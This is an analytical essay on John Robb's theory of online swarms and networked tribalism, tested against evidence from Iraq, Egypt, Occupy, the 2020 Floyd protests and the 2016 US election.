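# John Robb's theory of networked tribalism and online swarms

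## From the Iraq insurgency to the Arab Spring and Occupy: what Robb means by a swarm

Networked tribalism is a theory of online politics by John Robb, an American military analyst. Robb argues that social networks let strangers act together without leaders. At first they formed swarms, which are large crowds, online or in the streets, that gather quickly around a goal or an outrage, converge on a target and disperse. Later, he thinks, they formed networked tribes, which are lasting online groups with shared enemies and shared ways of interpreting events but often no agreed program. Robb based the idea of the tribe on his earlier idea of the swarm, which he developed by observing the war in Iraq.

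In *Networked Tribalism*, an October 2020 interview on the Voices of VR podcast, Robb said he flew counterterrorism missions for Air Force special operations for five years, took a business degree at Yale, and in the mid-1990s became one of the first professional internet analysts, at the technology research firm Forrester. From 2001 he helped run UserLand Software, which made early tools for writing and subscribing to blogs. He started his own blog, Global Guerrillas, in 2003 because the fighting in Iraq looked to him like open-source software development and he could find nobody else describing it that way. He published the book *Brave New War* in 2007.

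### Seventy groups and one goal

In *The Open-Source War*, a New York Times op-ed, Robb (2005) noted that the American military claimed to kill or capture 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month and estimated the insurgency at 12,000 to 20,000 fighters. At that rate the insurgency should have vanished within 20 months, yet attacks were rising. Robb allowed that the estimate might be far too low. The military's own explanation was that it faced a network of small autonomous groups, and Robb concluded that killing members or leaders would not bring down such a network.

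He usually counts about 70 groups (a reader's notes on *Brave New War* at Daily Kos give 75). They included several kinds of jihadist, Saddam loyalists, nationalists who had opposed Saddam, tribes and criminal gangs, and many of them would have been enemies in any other setting. A "plausible promise", a phrase Robb took from open-source software, united them. It means a single simple goal that nearly everyone can accept and that looks achievable, in this case getting the Americans out. Groups could take part while keeping their own reasons for wanting this and their own ideas of what should come next. Robb calls the result an open-source network. In his essay "Blitzing DC", reprinted in *“Flooding The Zone” and More Strategery* (2025), he adds that mass mobilization becomes possible when neither ideology nor religion is a barrier to entry.

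The groups fought the same enemy because they shared a goal, and Robb argues that they coordinated without orders by copying one another. He adapted his rules from Eric Raymond's "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", an essay on how volunteers build software. One rule, in *Open Source Warfare* (2005), is to release early and often, which for a guerrilla means trying new attacks on new targets without waiting for a perfect plan. If one group's new roadside bomb works, other groups learn of it through text messages and news reports and build the same thing without ever meeting its makers. This is called stigmergy, a term from the study of insects for coordination through traces left in shared surroundings, as when ants follow a scent trail. In a 2011 online discussion hosted by Jon Lebkowsky, *John Robb on War, Peace, and Resilient Communities*, Robb said that the tactics were the source code and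 that groups shared them by demonstration. On The Jim Rutt Show, in *John Robb on How a Networked Organization Blitzed D.C.*, he said the insurgents answered a $3 billion American counter-bomb program with fixes within two weeks, and innovated perhaps 30 times faster than the IRA had. That ratio is his own estimate, and it is hard to say what one would count to check it.

"Swarm" was a military term before Robb used it. In the late 1990s, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, working at the RAND Corporation, identified swarming as the way networks would fight, following the earlier forms of melee, massed formation and maneuver. In their definition, many small, dispersed units strike one point from all directions, then scatter and stand ready to combine again. Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine who reviewed *Brave New War* in Small Wars Journal's *Global Guerrillas* (2007), called it a brilliant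 synthesis and listed swarming and both men among its ingredients. Robb kept the convergence and dispersal but dropped the deliberate design. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's swarm looks shapeless but is deliberately structured, and Ronfeldt distinguishes it from the leaderless flocking of birds and bees. Robb's swarm is much closer to that kind of leaderless flocking.

Robb wrote in the 2005 op-ed that the insurgency showed few fault lines, so the military would not find a way to split it politically. Within two years the United States was paying Sunni tribesmen and former insurgents to fight al-Qaeda in Iraq, and by October 2007 Robb was arguing for funding and partnering with many local groups, in a post that Linuxlookup's *Open sourcing the US military* picked up. He had already proposed part of this approach in 2005, when he suggested using Shiite and Kurdish militias and warned of the horrible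 toll they would take, but he missed the fault lines within the insurgency. He later told Lebkowsky that networks like the insurgency treat anyone who tries to take control as damage, and that the other groups destroyed al-Qaeda in Iraq for that reason. That may well be right, but he offered the explanation after the fact.

### The same model without guns

Robb says he first saw an open-source protest in Colombia. In January 2008 a young engineer named Morales opened a Facebook page against the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army that held hundreds of hostages, and a month later Colombians marched under the slogan "No más FARC". Forero (2008), in *Facebook Used to Mobilize Against FARC*, reported a police count of nearly five million marchers in the country, with many thousands more abroad. (HuffPost puts the worldwide total at over 12 million, which is hard to square with that.)

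The promise had very little content. One organizer said the march stood neither for a humanitarian agreement over the hostages nor for a military rescue. On Robb's account, this is why so many people could come, while Rosato (2014), in *New Media and Peace Activism*, calls it sterile. Rosato also doubts that Facebook alone produced the turnout. About a quarter of Colombians used the internet in 2008, and some 3% had it at home. The page drew 160,000 supporters within days, but then television and the main newspaper took up the story, and one interview on the Caracol network brought in 30,000 more in a day. With this coverage and a message that suited President Uribe's government very well, the march was not much of a test of what a leaderless crowd can do.

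In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, and a revolt followed. Robb calls images of such victims "empathy triggers" and the family-like bond they create among strangers "fictive kinship." When Tunisia's president fell, Egyptians saw that a dictator could be removed, and their hope of removing Hosni Mubarak became a plausible promise. The first protest, on January 25, 2011, was far larger than expected. Three days later the crowds overwhelmed the security forces and took Tahrir Square in central Cairo.

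Mubarak could not break up the protests in the usual ways. Police can dismantle a hierarchy by arresting a low-ranking member and working up to the top, but an open-source network has no chain of command to follow. It does have leaders, Robb wrote in his post *EGYPT* (2011), but people follow them only as long as they offer good ways of reaching the goal. Leaders who coach gain support, while those who give orders or begin to add an ideology lose it, so jailing one deprives the movement of little more than a source of ideas. Concessions fail because a government needs to know what a crowd wants in order to satisfy it, and the people in Tahrir Square all wanted different things apart from the one demand Mubarak would not meet. Offering a new cabinet or a constitutional reform wins over a few people and leaves the rest where they were. Cutting communications works no better, in Robb's view,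 because it angers people who had stayed out of the protests.

The same looseness leaves the crowd without a shared agenda once it wins. In late January, Robb wrote that the movement would evaporate once Mubarak left office, because its members' different motives would split it again and again. Mubarak resigned on February 11, and Robb's forecast about the protesters proved to be a good one.

### What the Tahrir survey found

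Robb said on The Jim Rutt Show that the Egyptian protest came together largely online, which is easier to check than most of his claims. For *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest*, Tufekci and Wilson (2012) ran a four-day survey of people who had demonstrated in Tahrir Square, starting less than two weeks after Mubarak resigned. Their thirty interviewers first stopped people in the streets nearby. After about 100 interviews, they switched to snowball sampling, in which each respondent refers the team to others, because respondents were anxious and interruptions were too frequent. They completed 1,200 interviews and kept 1,050.

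Of the sample, 48.4% had first heard of the protests face to face, 28.3% through Facebook, 13.1% by telephone and 4% from satellite television. Twitter, texting and email accounted for about 1% each.

This weakens Robb's claim but doesn't refute it. The invitation for January 25 went out on a Facebook page, and people who heard about it in person may have heard from someone who read it there. About half the sample used Facebook to communicate about the protests, and those who did had roughly 40% higher odds of turning up on the first day, when a small turnout would have been most dangerous (though the association is significant only at the 10% level). The sample is also skewed. Four in five respondents had internet at home and most had degrees, which should inflate the online share, while recruiting by referral favors people with friends in the movement, who are the most likely to hear things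 in person. Tufekci and Wilson say that nobody can know how representative the sample was.

Other evidence supports this. Peace Magazine's *Egypt* cites a survey in which 72% of Egyptians got news of the events by word of mouth from family and friends. *Social media in the 2011 Egyptian uprising* (2014) compares demonstrators with sympathizers who stayed home, and concludes that grievances, free time and personal connections separated the two groups more than new media did. It seems that activists called the protest online and Egyptians then recruited one another mostly in person.

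The Egyptian uprising was also not entirely leaderless. The April 6 Youth Movement, which helped plan the January protests, began as a Facebook group supporting striking workers in the Delta city of Mahalla in 2008. According to Peace Magazine, its partners in the planning included the youth wing of the Muslim Brotherhood, the country's largest Islamist organization. Egyptians also had earlier experience of protest. MERIP's *The Praxis of the Egyptian Revolution* (2011) dates the wave of street protest from 2000. Roughly a third of the Tahrir sample had protested before, and a similar share had belonged to a union, party, charity or other such group. But about two thirds had never been to a protest, and Robb's model is about these people.

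SpaceWar's *Megabyte revolution*, a 2011 commentary, called the army Egypt's most popular institution and put the generals' share of the economy somewhere between 20 and 45%. The crowds, joined in the last days by spreading strikes, made Mubarak very hard to keep, but the generals made the decision to drop him. Three days after Mubarak resigned, Naguib's *Sorry for the inconvenience* described their council as the supreme institution in the country. The Brotherhood won the presidency in 2012 and the army took it back a year later. Both were hierarchies with members, money and a chain of command, so their success fits Robb's view that a swarm can remove a ruler but cannot rule. It also shows that his model leaves out what the soldiers do. In September 2011 he told Lebkowsky that most of the Arab uprisings looked likely to succeed, and he named Syria. Much of Syria's army stood by Bashar al-Assad,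 who lasted another thirteen years.

### Is any of this new?

Critics were already calling Robb a technological determinist before the Arab Spring, meaning that he explains political events by the tools people have. Maria (2010), who said she had not read the book, accused him of "tech-determinist hyperbole" in *Money for old rope?*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. She asked whether Michael Collins had not done the same against the British ninety years earlier. One commenter answered that Collins ran a conventional hierarchy with central command and supply. Maria replied that he had tried to impose one on self-forming local units, with limited success. During the Tunisian revolt, a commenter at Small Wars Journal compared it to Manila in 1986 and argued that the protesters' tools had not created the protest.

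Robb had invited some of this. In the interview that provoked Maria's post, he told Boing Boing that a Nigerian rebel group's attacks on oil facilities had driven oil to $147 a barrel and so helped set off the financial panic of 2008. He put the return on investment at a billion percent.

Robb's best reply is to claim less. Networks let people copy a success faster and more easily, so larger coalitions can hold together without a common ideology or a command, but networks do not supply the grievance or the courage. Robb has said things close to this. He wrote in January 2011 that online links help a revolt to form and that it can then do without them for a while, which fits Egypt, where protesters stayed in the square after the internet was shut down. He told Lebkowsky that groups often fall into open-source warfare naturally, because they are weak. On this narrower claim, Collins and the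 Iraqi insurgents differ in degree, and Robb can accept the finding in *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy* (Parunak 2005) that people coordinated by stigmergy long before computers.

A difference of degree has to be measured, and Robb measures very little apart from the IRA ratio. He also goes beyond this modest claim when he writes in the 2025 essay that the new media are rewiring our minds.

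### Why swarms fade

Robb says swarms fade because their members share only the goal, so when they reach it they have no reason to stay. The Egyptian uprising fits this explanation, but Occupy Wall Street, the encampment that began in a New York park in September 2011, fits it much less well.

Robb (2011), in *Occupy Wall Street (the theory)*, treated Occupy as a textbook open-source protest. Its name, which came from the activist magazine Adbusters, contained the promise, and the protesters showed it was plausible by setting up camp. He advised them to welcome anyone who disliked Wall Street for any reason, let everyone innovate, copy what worked, and ignore anybody who proposed a larger agenda or claimed to own the movement. He thought such protests might bring down a giant bank or an American president within five years, but neither happened. *Net, square, everywhere?* reports that most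 of the small group in the park on the first two days had heard of the event online, so on that point Occupy fits his theory better than Egypt does. But about half of them were veterans of earlier movements, and by December DuBois (2011), in *Occupy Wall Street*, was describing real organization behind the refusal to have a single representative, with goals that varied from city to city.

Occupy's weak point was its promise, the goal its members shared. Protesters who wanted to remove Mubarak knew when they would be finished, but "Occupy Wall Street" was more or less accomplished on the first day, and after that nobody could say what would count as winning. In November the police cleared the park, and the movement dwindled without changing Wall Street, although by Robb's account clearing a camp should not have been enough to stop it.

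In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who co-wrote the Tahrir survey, argues that organizers of a big march before the internet had to spend months arranging buses, money and permits, and learned to make decisions together as they did so. Movements that fill a square in days skip that stage, she argues, and then cannot choose negotiators, settle on demands or change tactics when their first one stops working. She calls this a tactical freeze. Her account agrees with Robb's about Egypt, but they differ on movements that have not reached their goal. Robb expects the crowd to keep growing and innovating, while Tufekci expects it to stall, as Occupy did. If she is right, Robb's advice to ignore anyone with a larger agenda would help cause the freeze.

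Robb's picture of constant innovation came from Iraq, where a cell of five men could try a new bomb without asking anyone. A crowd in a park can only act together, so it needs some way of deciding. This difference is probably the weakest point in the analogy between insurgency and protest. Swarming has a drawback even for insurgents. Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, judges that swarming networks like Iraq's are harder to eradicate than older guerrilla armies but have more trouble gathering the power to replace a state.

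A swarm can also end by joining a more durable organization. Robb saw the same open-source pattern in the early Tea Party, the American anti-tax movement of 2009, before it was, in his word, "mainstreamed", which he considered a loss. Yet the Tea Party got its candidates into Congress through Republican primaries, and Occupy achieved nothing comparable.

Four years after the Colombian march, Rosato found its Facebook page still active. The huge crowd had long since left, and no social movement had grown out of it. The people who remained were posting attacks on the FARC and on anyone they suspected of sympathizing with it, including the Supreme Court.

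## How shared outrage turns strangers into a tribe

The Colombians still posting on that page had the same enemy even after the crowd left, and Robb now thinks a shared enemy is what makes online groups last. Opposing an enemy, unlike pursuing a swarm's goal, is never finished. Robb told Voices of VR that he had hoped open-source politics might do some good, and he sees tribalism as what it became when it went wrong.

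### From a flood of posts to a common enemy

Robb's argument begins with information overload. He uses the term "packetized media" for the posts, short videos, images and memes that users have to assemble into their own account of events. Someone reading a long article can think it over and form an opinion, but nobody can do that with thousands of fragments a day, so people scan them and pick out the ones that fit a pattern they already have in mind, such as police racism or elite corruption. Robb calls this pattern matching. People can do it alone, but he told OODA Loop in 2021 that millions of them can also curate one pattern together, and that such patterns are the basis for much of today's tribalism. In *Tribal Terrorism*, a post from April 2026, he describes the networked tribe as a first, crude solution to the overload. People used to rely on older stories, such as nationalism, for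 some of this sorting. UnHerd's *How Twitter forced us to hate* (2022) explains Robb's view that these stories lost their authority through the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the financial crisis and the internet.

Some fragments, like the images of Bouazizi in Tunisia, also act as empathy triggers. They make viewers involuntarily feel the victim's situation and take the victim's side. Robb compares this to a rat tensing up when it sees another rat getting an electric shock. In *empathy triggers*, he argues that a captioned photograph of a victim has a muted effect in a newspaper or on television but can set off a much stronger reaction in a social media post. He thinks this is because social media strips out the surrounding cues that help viewers keep their distance.

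People who react in this way come to feel related. Robb borrowed the term "fictive kinship" from anthropologists, who use it for ties such as those between godparents and godchildren or between blood brothers. By Robb's test, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Tribal Fictive Kinship*, people are your fictive kin if you respond to an injury to them as you would to an injury in your own family. In a networked tribe, the bond includes the victim and everyone outraged on the victim's behalf. Robb says members feel unlimited empathy for this group and none for the enemy.

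Online tribes also unite around an enemy instead of a program. Older tribes told stories about what they had overcome together and why they were better together. Robb doubts that an online tribe can agree on such a story, because its members have no common religion or moral framework. He says two anti-racists may disagree about what justice requires but immediately agree that a particular person is a racist. So members spend their time collecting examples of what the enemy does.

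This kind of tribe is hard to correct. Robb says that when a story turns out to be a hoax, people tell him it doesn't matter because the same thing is happening everywhere. To ask how they came to believe the hoax, they would have to question the whole pattern they see, which has become part of their identity.

Robb's argument has a problem because he says both that empathy is involuntary and that members withhold it from their enemies. If people can watch an enemy suffer and feel nothing, their empathy already depends on their loyalties, so the tribe must partly exist before the video that is supposed to create it.

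### The George Floyd protests

On May 25, 2020, Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes and killed him. Darnella Frazier, who was 17, filmed it on her phone and posted the video. UnHerd calls what followed the clearest example of Robb's theory. Users immediately fitted the clip to the pattern of systemic racism, so their anger extended beyond Chauvin and his department to the United States as a whole. Robb says that a person watching the video *is* George Floyd for as long as it lasts. In his account, viewers who shared that experience became kin, and anyone who failed to share it became the enemy. The same thing then happened on the right, where users passed around footage of looting, arson and assaults and fitted it to patterns about rioters and "antifa terrorists".

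The claim about missing context is weak here, because viewers who saw only Frazier's raw video knew more than viewers who had only the official statement. UnHerd says that older media would have added expert commentary and quotes from the local police. But the police had first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident", and Gaines points out in *Reflections on Ben Okri, Goenawan Mohamad, and the 2020 Global Uprisings* that the video refuted their account.

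Robb is about half right that the protesters agreed only on what they opposed. "Defund the police" was their best-known demand, but only a quarter of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center that June wanted to cut police spending in their area. In the same survey, however, two thirds wanted civilians to be able to sue officers for misconduct, and about nine in ten wanted a federal database of officers accused of it. The marchers probably agreed on at least as much as the general public did. The Movement for Black Lives, a coalition of activist groups, had also published a detailed platform in 2016, though nobody had to accept it to march.

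The Floyd video needed no correction, so an older case better tests whether corrections fail. "Hands up, don't shoot" became a slogan after a policeman killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. The Justice Department reported the next year that it had found no reliable witness to say Brown had his hands up in surrender. Protesters were still chanting the words in 2020. Many would reasonably answer that the chant had by then long stood for police killings in general, which is very close to the answer Robb predicts.

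In *Igniting Minneapolis*, Robb (2026) looks back on the protests as an unqualified success from the participants' point of view. He writes that the protests spread to nearly every city, the police were largely passive, absent or supportive, opponents kept quiet, and the major media ignored or explained away the considerable violence.

He is right about the scale. Buchanan, Bui and Patel (2020), in a New York Times analysis of four polls, estimated that between 15 and 26 million Americans had taken part in the protests by early July. People may overstate their participation to pollsters, but even half the lower figure would be enormous. Many of them were used to online politics. According to *#BlackLivesMatter*, an article in the California Law Review, more than half of Americans had engaged in political or social activism on social media before Floyd's death, and 32% had used it to urge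 others to act.

The data on violence and policing support Robb's account less well. ACLED, an organization that tracks political violence, counted more than 7,750 demonstrations linked to Black Lives Matter between late May and late August 2020, and classed about 93% of them as peaceful. "Mostly peaceful" was therefore an accurate description, although the rest caused insured losses of between $1 billion and $2 billion. The authorities intervened in just over 9% of the demonstrations, three times the rate for other protests that summer, and when they did, they used force more often than not. The police were passive at most of the protests, probably because there was little for them to do. Robb's description fits Minneapolis better, since officers there abandoned a station and rioters burned it. The president's threat on June 1 to send in the army also counts against Robb's claim that opposition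 was muted.

The later polling bears most directly on Robb's idea of a bond. Pew found that 67% of American adults supported Black Lives Matter in June 2020, 55% that September, 51% in 2023 and 52% in 2025. Between June and September 2020, support fell from 60% to 45% among white adults but stayed close to 87% among Black adults. If the video bonded strangers, the bond faded by September for many of them, but it lasted among people who already had reason to identify with Floyd.

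In *Welcome to the Swarm*, Fernández borrows the term "memetic tribe" from Peter Limberg, a researcher of online culture, and lists Black Lives Matter as one. He argues that such tribes outlive swarms because they have a name, known influencers and a stock of shared memes, stories and manifestos. This description fits the movement, which dates from 2013, better than it fits the millions who marched. Most marchers behaved like a swarm, gathering around an existing tribe and then going home. Fernández's tribes differ from Robb's in that a shared culture holds them together, and they could in principle do without an enemy.

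### What researchers have found about outrage

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) provide the best-known evidence that enemies attract more attention than friends, in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. They collected about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, and counted the words that referred to each political side. Each additional word about the opposing side raised the odds of a share by about 67%. This association was nearly five times as strong as that between negative language in general and sharing. On Facebook, posts with more words about the other side tended to get more angry reactions, while posts with more words about the poster's own side tended to get more hearts.

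This fits Robb's claim about enemies, but the study is correlational, and its posts came from politicians and publishers, who have their own reasons for attacking opponents. Sharing a post also does not show that someone treats a stranger as a sister.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) came closer to showing cause and effect. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that changed the order of their feeds for ten days. Some saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw more. Seeing fewer made people feel about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the American average. Two points is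 a small change for one person, but ten days is a short time, and nobody knows whether the effect would add up over years or level off. The experiment supports Robb's claim that hostile posts create hostility, but it did not measure whether they also create kinship, the part of his theory that most needs evidence.

Reny and Newman (2021) tested something close to the empathy trigger in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*. Using large weekly surveys from before and after Floyd's death, they found that liberals and people with little racial prejudice came to think worse of the police and to see more discrimination against Black Americans. Conservatives and more prejudiced respondents changed little or only briefly. The surveys can't separate the effect of the video from that of the protests and news coverage. Still, if the video had affected everyone involuntarily,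 opinion should have shifted more evenly across these groups.

Corrections work somewhat better than Robb expects. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not measurably change. This suggests a weaker but probably better claim than Robb's, that people will give up a false belief as long as they can keep the loyalty that went with it.

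### A video from Dundee

In August 2025 a man in Dundee, Scotland, filmed a girl, reported to be 12 or 14, who was holding a knife and an axe and shouting at him. According to Bella Caledonia's *Flegs, Rylan and the Memeification of Dundee* (2025), Elon Musk and the anti-Islam activist Tommy Robinson were among those who shared the clip as proof that a brave girl was defending herself against a predatory immigrant. UnHerd (2025) mocked the popular American version, in which she was a warrior queen facing hordes of Islamic immigrants, and noted that people in Dundee were discussing it with much less mythology. Washington Examiner's *Viral video of Scottish girl with knife exposes Western antidiscrimination madness* complained that early Scottish reports gave the weapons charge but left out circumstances obvious to anyone who watched the video.

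Robb argues that viewers saw a daughter or a younger sister in danger. The enemy came from a story they already knew, about immigrant men who prey on girls with the help of a corrupt government. The clip lasted 44 seconds, and a crowdfunder for the girl raised more than £62,000, according to Christian Today.

The police warned that misinformation was spreading, and Bella Caledonia, a left-leaning magazine, said that the facts seemed very different and that the far right was exploiting a panic. In *Hollow State End Game* (June 2026), Robb wrote that the man who filmed the video had been convicted, along with his sister, of assaulting the girl and her sister, and that this vindicated the nationalist account. He cites no court report. If he is right about the convictions, the people who dismissed the girl's side were matching patterns too.

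But Robb seems to be fitting Dundee to a pattern of his own. An assault by two people is not evidence of an invasion or of a complicit government. He also says the authorities suppressed coverage, without showing that they did. Scottish law restricts what the press may report about children in criminal cases and about any case before trial, which would explain much of the silence.

### Conformity without a state

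A tribe can turn on its own members and on bystanders as well as on its enemies. Robb calls the result alignment (unrelated to AI alignment), meaning pressure that brings people, companies and institutions to hold and enforce one view. His model is *Gleichschaltung*, or "coordination", the process by which the Nazis brought Germany's regional governments, professions, unions and clubs into line in 1933 and 1934. Robb told Voices of VR that the real novelty of fascism was that it aligned a capitalist country's many private organizations by getting rid of the people in each one who disagreed.

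Robb feared that a network could now enforce conformity without a government. Strangers find someone who has said the wrong thing, shame that person, and press employers and platforms to cut them off. Everyone nearby joins in because they are afraid of being next, so no secret police is needed. Robb thought the outcome could be worse than any earlier totalitarianism because it would reach into everything people do.

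Robb uses "networked fascism" for the version in which governments and companies support a single approved narrative. He told OODA Loop that in China the government sets the direction and companies obey, while in the United States he expected companies to be something like partners with the government, mostly on behalf of progressive causes. He saw the big platforms' removal of Trump in January 2021 as a large step in that direction.

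Robb's comparison with Nazi Germany leaves out most of the coercion. He says that the Nazis had no major overarching ideology in this process, and he describes organized labor as merged into one big union with excellent benefits, including cruises. But stormtroopers occupied the union offices on May 2, 1933, and arrested the leaders. A law passed that April had already driven Jews and political opponents out of the civil service, and Dachau had been open since March. Robb has a point about willing conformity, since many German associations expelled their Jewish members before anyone ordered them to, but they did so under a government that had banned every rival party by July.

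An American who lost a job over a post in 2020 suffered real harm, but could still sue, vote, look for other work or join the other tribe. Robb's theory has at least two tribes, which *Gleichschaltung* would not have allowed. The alignment he described also proved reversible. In a December 2025 post, he credited Musk's purchase of Twitter with holding it off, which suggests that it had depended heavily on who owned the platforms.

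### Is it a tribe?

Robb takes the word "tribe" partly from David Ronfeldt, the RAND analyst who helped define swarming. In a 1996 paper, Ronfeldt divided societies into four forms of organization: the kinship-based tribe, the hierarchical institution such as an army or a state, the competitive market, and the collaborative network, such as activist groups working together. The tribe is the oldest form and the network the newest, so a "networked tribe" is an odd combination in his scheme. He does allow the forms to mix, and he wrote a long working paper on the tribal form in 2007. But Robb thinks networks are bringing back the tribe, whereas Ronfeldt hoped they would add something new to society.

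Robb once defined a tribe more strictly. In a March 2009 post, which Udhay Shankar N copied to a mailing list, he wrote that a tribe protects its members and its members protect the tribe, and that without this two-way loyalty "you have a Kiwanis club". Most people who share an outrage online have no such loyalty to each other. The Dundee crowdfunder was an exception, and so were the donations of around $30 million in 2020 to the Minnesota Freedom Fund, a small charity that paid bail for protesters. But giving money once to a stranger is only a weak form of kinship.

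Many anthropologists and historians would rather drop the word "tribe". The historian Chris Lowe argues in *The Trouble with Tribe* that it has no consistent meaning, since people apply it to both small bands and kingdoms of millions. He also objects that it makes modern political conflicts in Africa look primitive and timeless. Robb similarly makes modern conflict look primitive and timeless when he treats hatred of outsiders as the natural state to which people return, although tribal societies also traded, intermarried and made alliances with their neighbors.

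Morton Fried argued in *The Notion of Tribe* (1975) that most clearly bounded tribes were not ancient. They formed when states put pressure on more loosely organized populations, which then drew together and acquired names, borders and leaders. On that view, a group that exists because of its enemy is a fairly ordinary tribe, and the positive founding story that Robb finds lacking in online tribes may often have come later in other tribes.

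## From the 2016 election to Minneapolis: how swarms became lasting political networks

Robb dates networked tribalism to the 2016 US presidential campaign, although the movement he describes from that year looks more like the Iraqi insurgency than a tribe. Its plausible promise, the one goal its members shared, was to elect Donald Trump. On The Jim Rutt Show, Robb said people joined because globalization had not made them better off, because they saw corruption in Washington, or for other reasons. He thinks they wanted Trump less as a president than as a grenade to throw at the establishment.

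Much of the work happened on The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum on the discussion site Reddit, whose users interviewed Robb a week after they interviewed Trump. Members posted memes and slogans, and others altered them or voted them up or down. Fox News and Trump's staff picked up some of the popular ones, which gave the forum new material. Robb calls The_Donald an idea factory outside the campaign's control. Jim Rutt, the show's host, opposed Trump but tracked how phrases rose and fell on the forum. He thinks most of the memes came from the message board 4chan and The_Donald amplified them. In both accounts, people copied whatever worked, as the bomb makers in Iraq had done.

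Robb calls the resulting tactics maneuver warfare, a term he takes from the school of John Boyd, an Air Force colonel. Boyd argued that the side that observes, interprets, decides and acts faster will win, because its opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. In Robb's online version, supporters change the subject so often, with new claims, memes and feints, that party leaders and journalists can no longer think clearly.

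### The Access Hollywood tape

On October 7, 2016, the Washington Post published a 2005 recording in which Trump boasted to a host of the television show *Access Hollywood* about grabbing women by the genitals. His campaign survived, although many commentators declared it finished. Robb explains in "Blitzing DC" that the insurgents had united around getting a disruptive man into office, and the tape did not make him any less disruptive. So they put little effort into defending him, and within hours they had dismissed the remarks as locker-room talk and turned the discussion to Hillary Clinton's scandals.

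Online reaction was fast. Magdy and Darwish (2016), in *Trump vs. Hillary Analyzing Viral Tweets during US Presidential Elections 2016*, collected the 50 most retweeted election tweets for each day of September and October and had people label them by the candidate they favored. On the day the tape came out, pro-Clinton tweets drew 58% of the retweets and pro-Trump tweets 35%. The most popular tweet was a condemnation of Trump by Jeb Bush, a fellow Republican. But pro-Trump tweets led on all the other days of October except the 26th.

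It is less clear that a leaderless crowd did this. Trump's own account supplied 54% of the pro-Trump retweets in October, and WikiLeaks, which was publishing hacked emails from Clinton's campaign chairman, came next. Trump himself called the tape "locker room banter" in a statement on the first day, and two days later he appeared before a debate with women who accused Bill Clinton of sexual misconduct. In Robb's favor, Clinton's side depended on her account about as heavily, and 198 different users wrote the viral pro-Trump tweets that month, against 110 for hers. (A sample of the most popular tweets will always favor famous accounts, and this one misses Reddit altogether.)

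Some evidence supports the idea that voters judged Trump by how disruptive he would be. In the 2016 exit poll, 39% of voters said the quality they cared about most was the ability to bring change, and more than four in five of them chose Trump. However, about nine in ten Republicans voted for him, and about the same share had voted in 2012 for Mitt Romney, a conventional candidate. Party loyalty is probably the main reason the tape did so little damage.

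### Did Twitter win votes for Trump?

Robb wrote in December 2025 that Trump's ability to bypass the media in 2016 was entirely due to Twitter. On the separate question of votes, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) conclude in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* that Twitter lost Trump some.

Twitter users are younger, more urban and more liberal than other Americans, so Fujiwara and colleagues couldn't simply compare counties with many and few users. Instead, they used the accident that Twitter first became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007. Counties where more of the festival's Twitter followers joined that month still had more users years later than counties whose followers had joined earlier. The number who joined then is unrelated to how counties voted before Twitter existed, as far back as 1924, but it predicts the presidential results in 2016 and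 2020. They estimate that 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's share of the vote by 0.2 percentage points in both years, mainly because moderates and independents moved to the Democrat. They found no comparable effect on Republicans running for Congress.

This is evidence against the idea that the memes converted undecided voters. Robb mostly makes a different claim, that the memes paralyzed politicians and journalists, and a comparison between counties can't test it. If one of Trump's tweets led the evening news, people in every county saw it, whether or not they used Twitter. The study also leaves out Facebook, which Trump's digital director credited with the campaign's fundraising. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election, so almost any influence could have changed the result, which is a good reason to doubt explanations that single one out.

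### How each network tried to last

Robb says the insurgency dispersed after Trump won, as a swarm should, and left him to fight the establishment alone. If so, I would expect The_Donald to have emptied.

Trump's supporters may have stopped inventing new tactics, but they stayed politically active. The subreddit r/The_Donald kept growing and had about 790,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in June 2020. Trump also won 11 million more votes in 2020 than in 2016.

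The blue network is Robb's name for the online coalition against Trump, which he distinguishes from the Democratic Party. He says it formed in 2017 and was the first to find a way to last. Its members shared a moral standard, defined by opposition to evils such as racism, sexism and colonialism, and they treated anyone who fell short of it as an enemy. Robb calls their method moral warfare, another of Boyd's ideas. One side keeps accusing the other of wickedness until people are ashamed to be associated with the accused side and its coalition breaks into groups that no longer cooperate.

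Rutt gave an example from MIT, which in 2021 invited the geophysicist Dorian Abbot to lecture on the atmospheres of distant planets. Abbot had co-written a Newsweek article criticizing diversity programs. Graduate students campaigned against him on Twitter, and the department withdrew the invitation.

Robb believes the same pressure decided the 2020 election. He says activists persuaded the social media companies that Trump's supporters were a threat, and that Trump had nearly vanished from Facebook and Twitter by election day. This is wrong about Trump himself, who had more than 80 million Twitter followers throughout the campaign. Fujiwara and colleagues found that tweets mentioning him far outnumbered those mentioning Joe Biden. Twitter did block links to a New York Post story about Biden's son that October, and people still disagree whether the company's internal files show favoritism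 toward Democrats or an attempt to stay neutral.

On January 6, 2021, two months after the election, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, and within a week Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had all suspended him. Robb treats the speed of the suspensions as evidence that the companies had come into alignment. They may well have copied one another, and some of their employees were demanding a ban. But they were all responding to the same riot, so they could have reached the same decision at the same time without a network pushing them.

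In Robb's view, the blue network then failed because its standard demanded too much. Any compromise offended some faction, so members couldn't restrain their own side's excesses or adapt when opponents changed the subject. Rutt thinks the public had had enough by the summer of 2021, but Robb thinks the network would have crushed this discontent if Elon Musk had not bought Twitter in October 2022.

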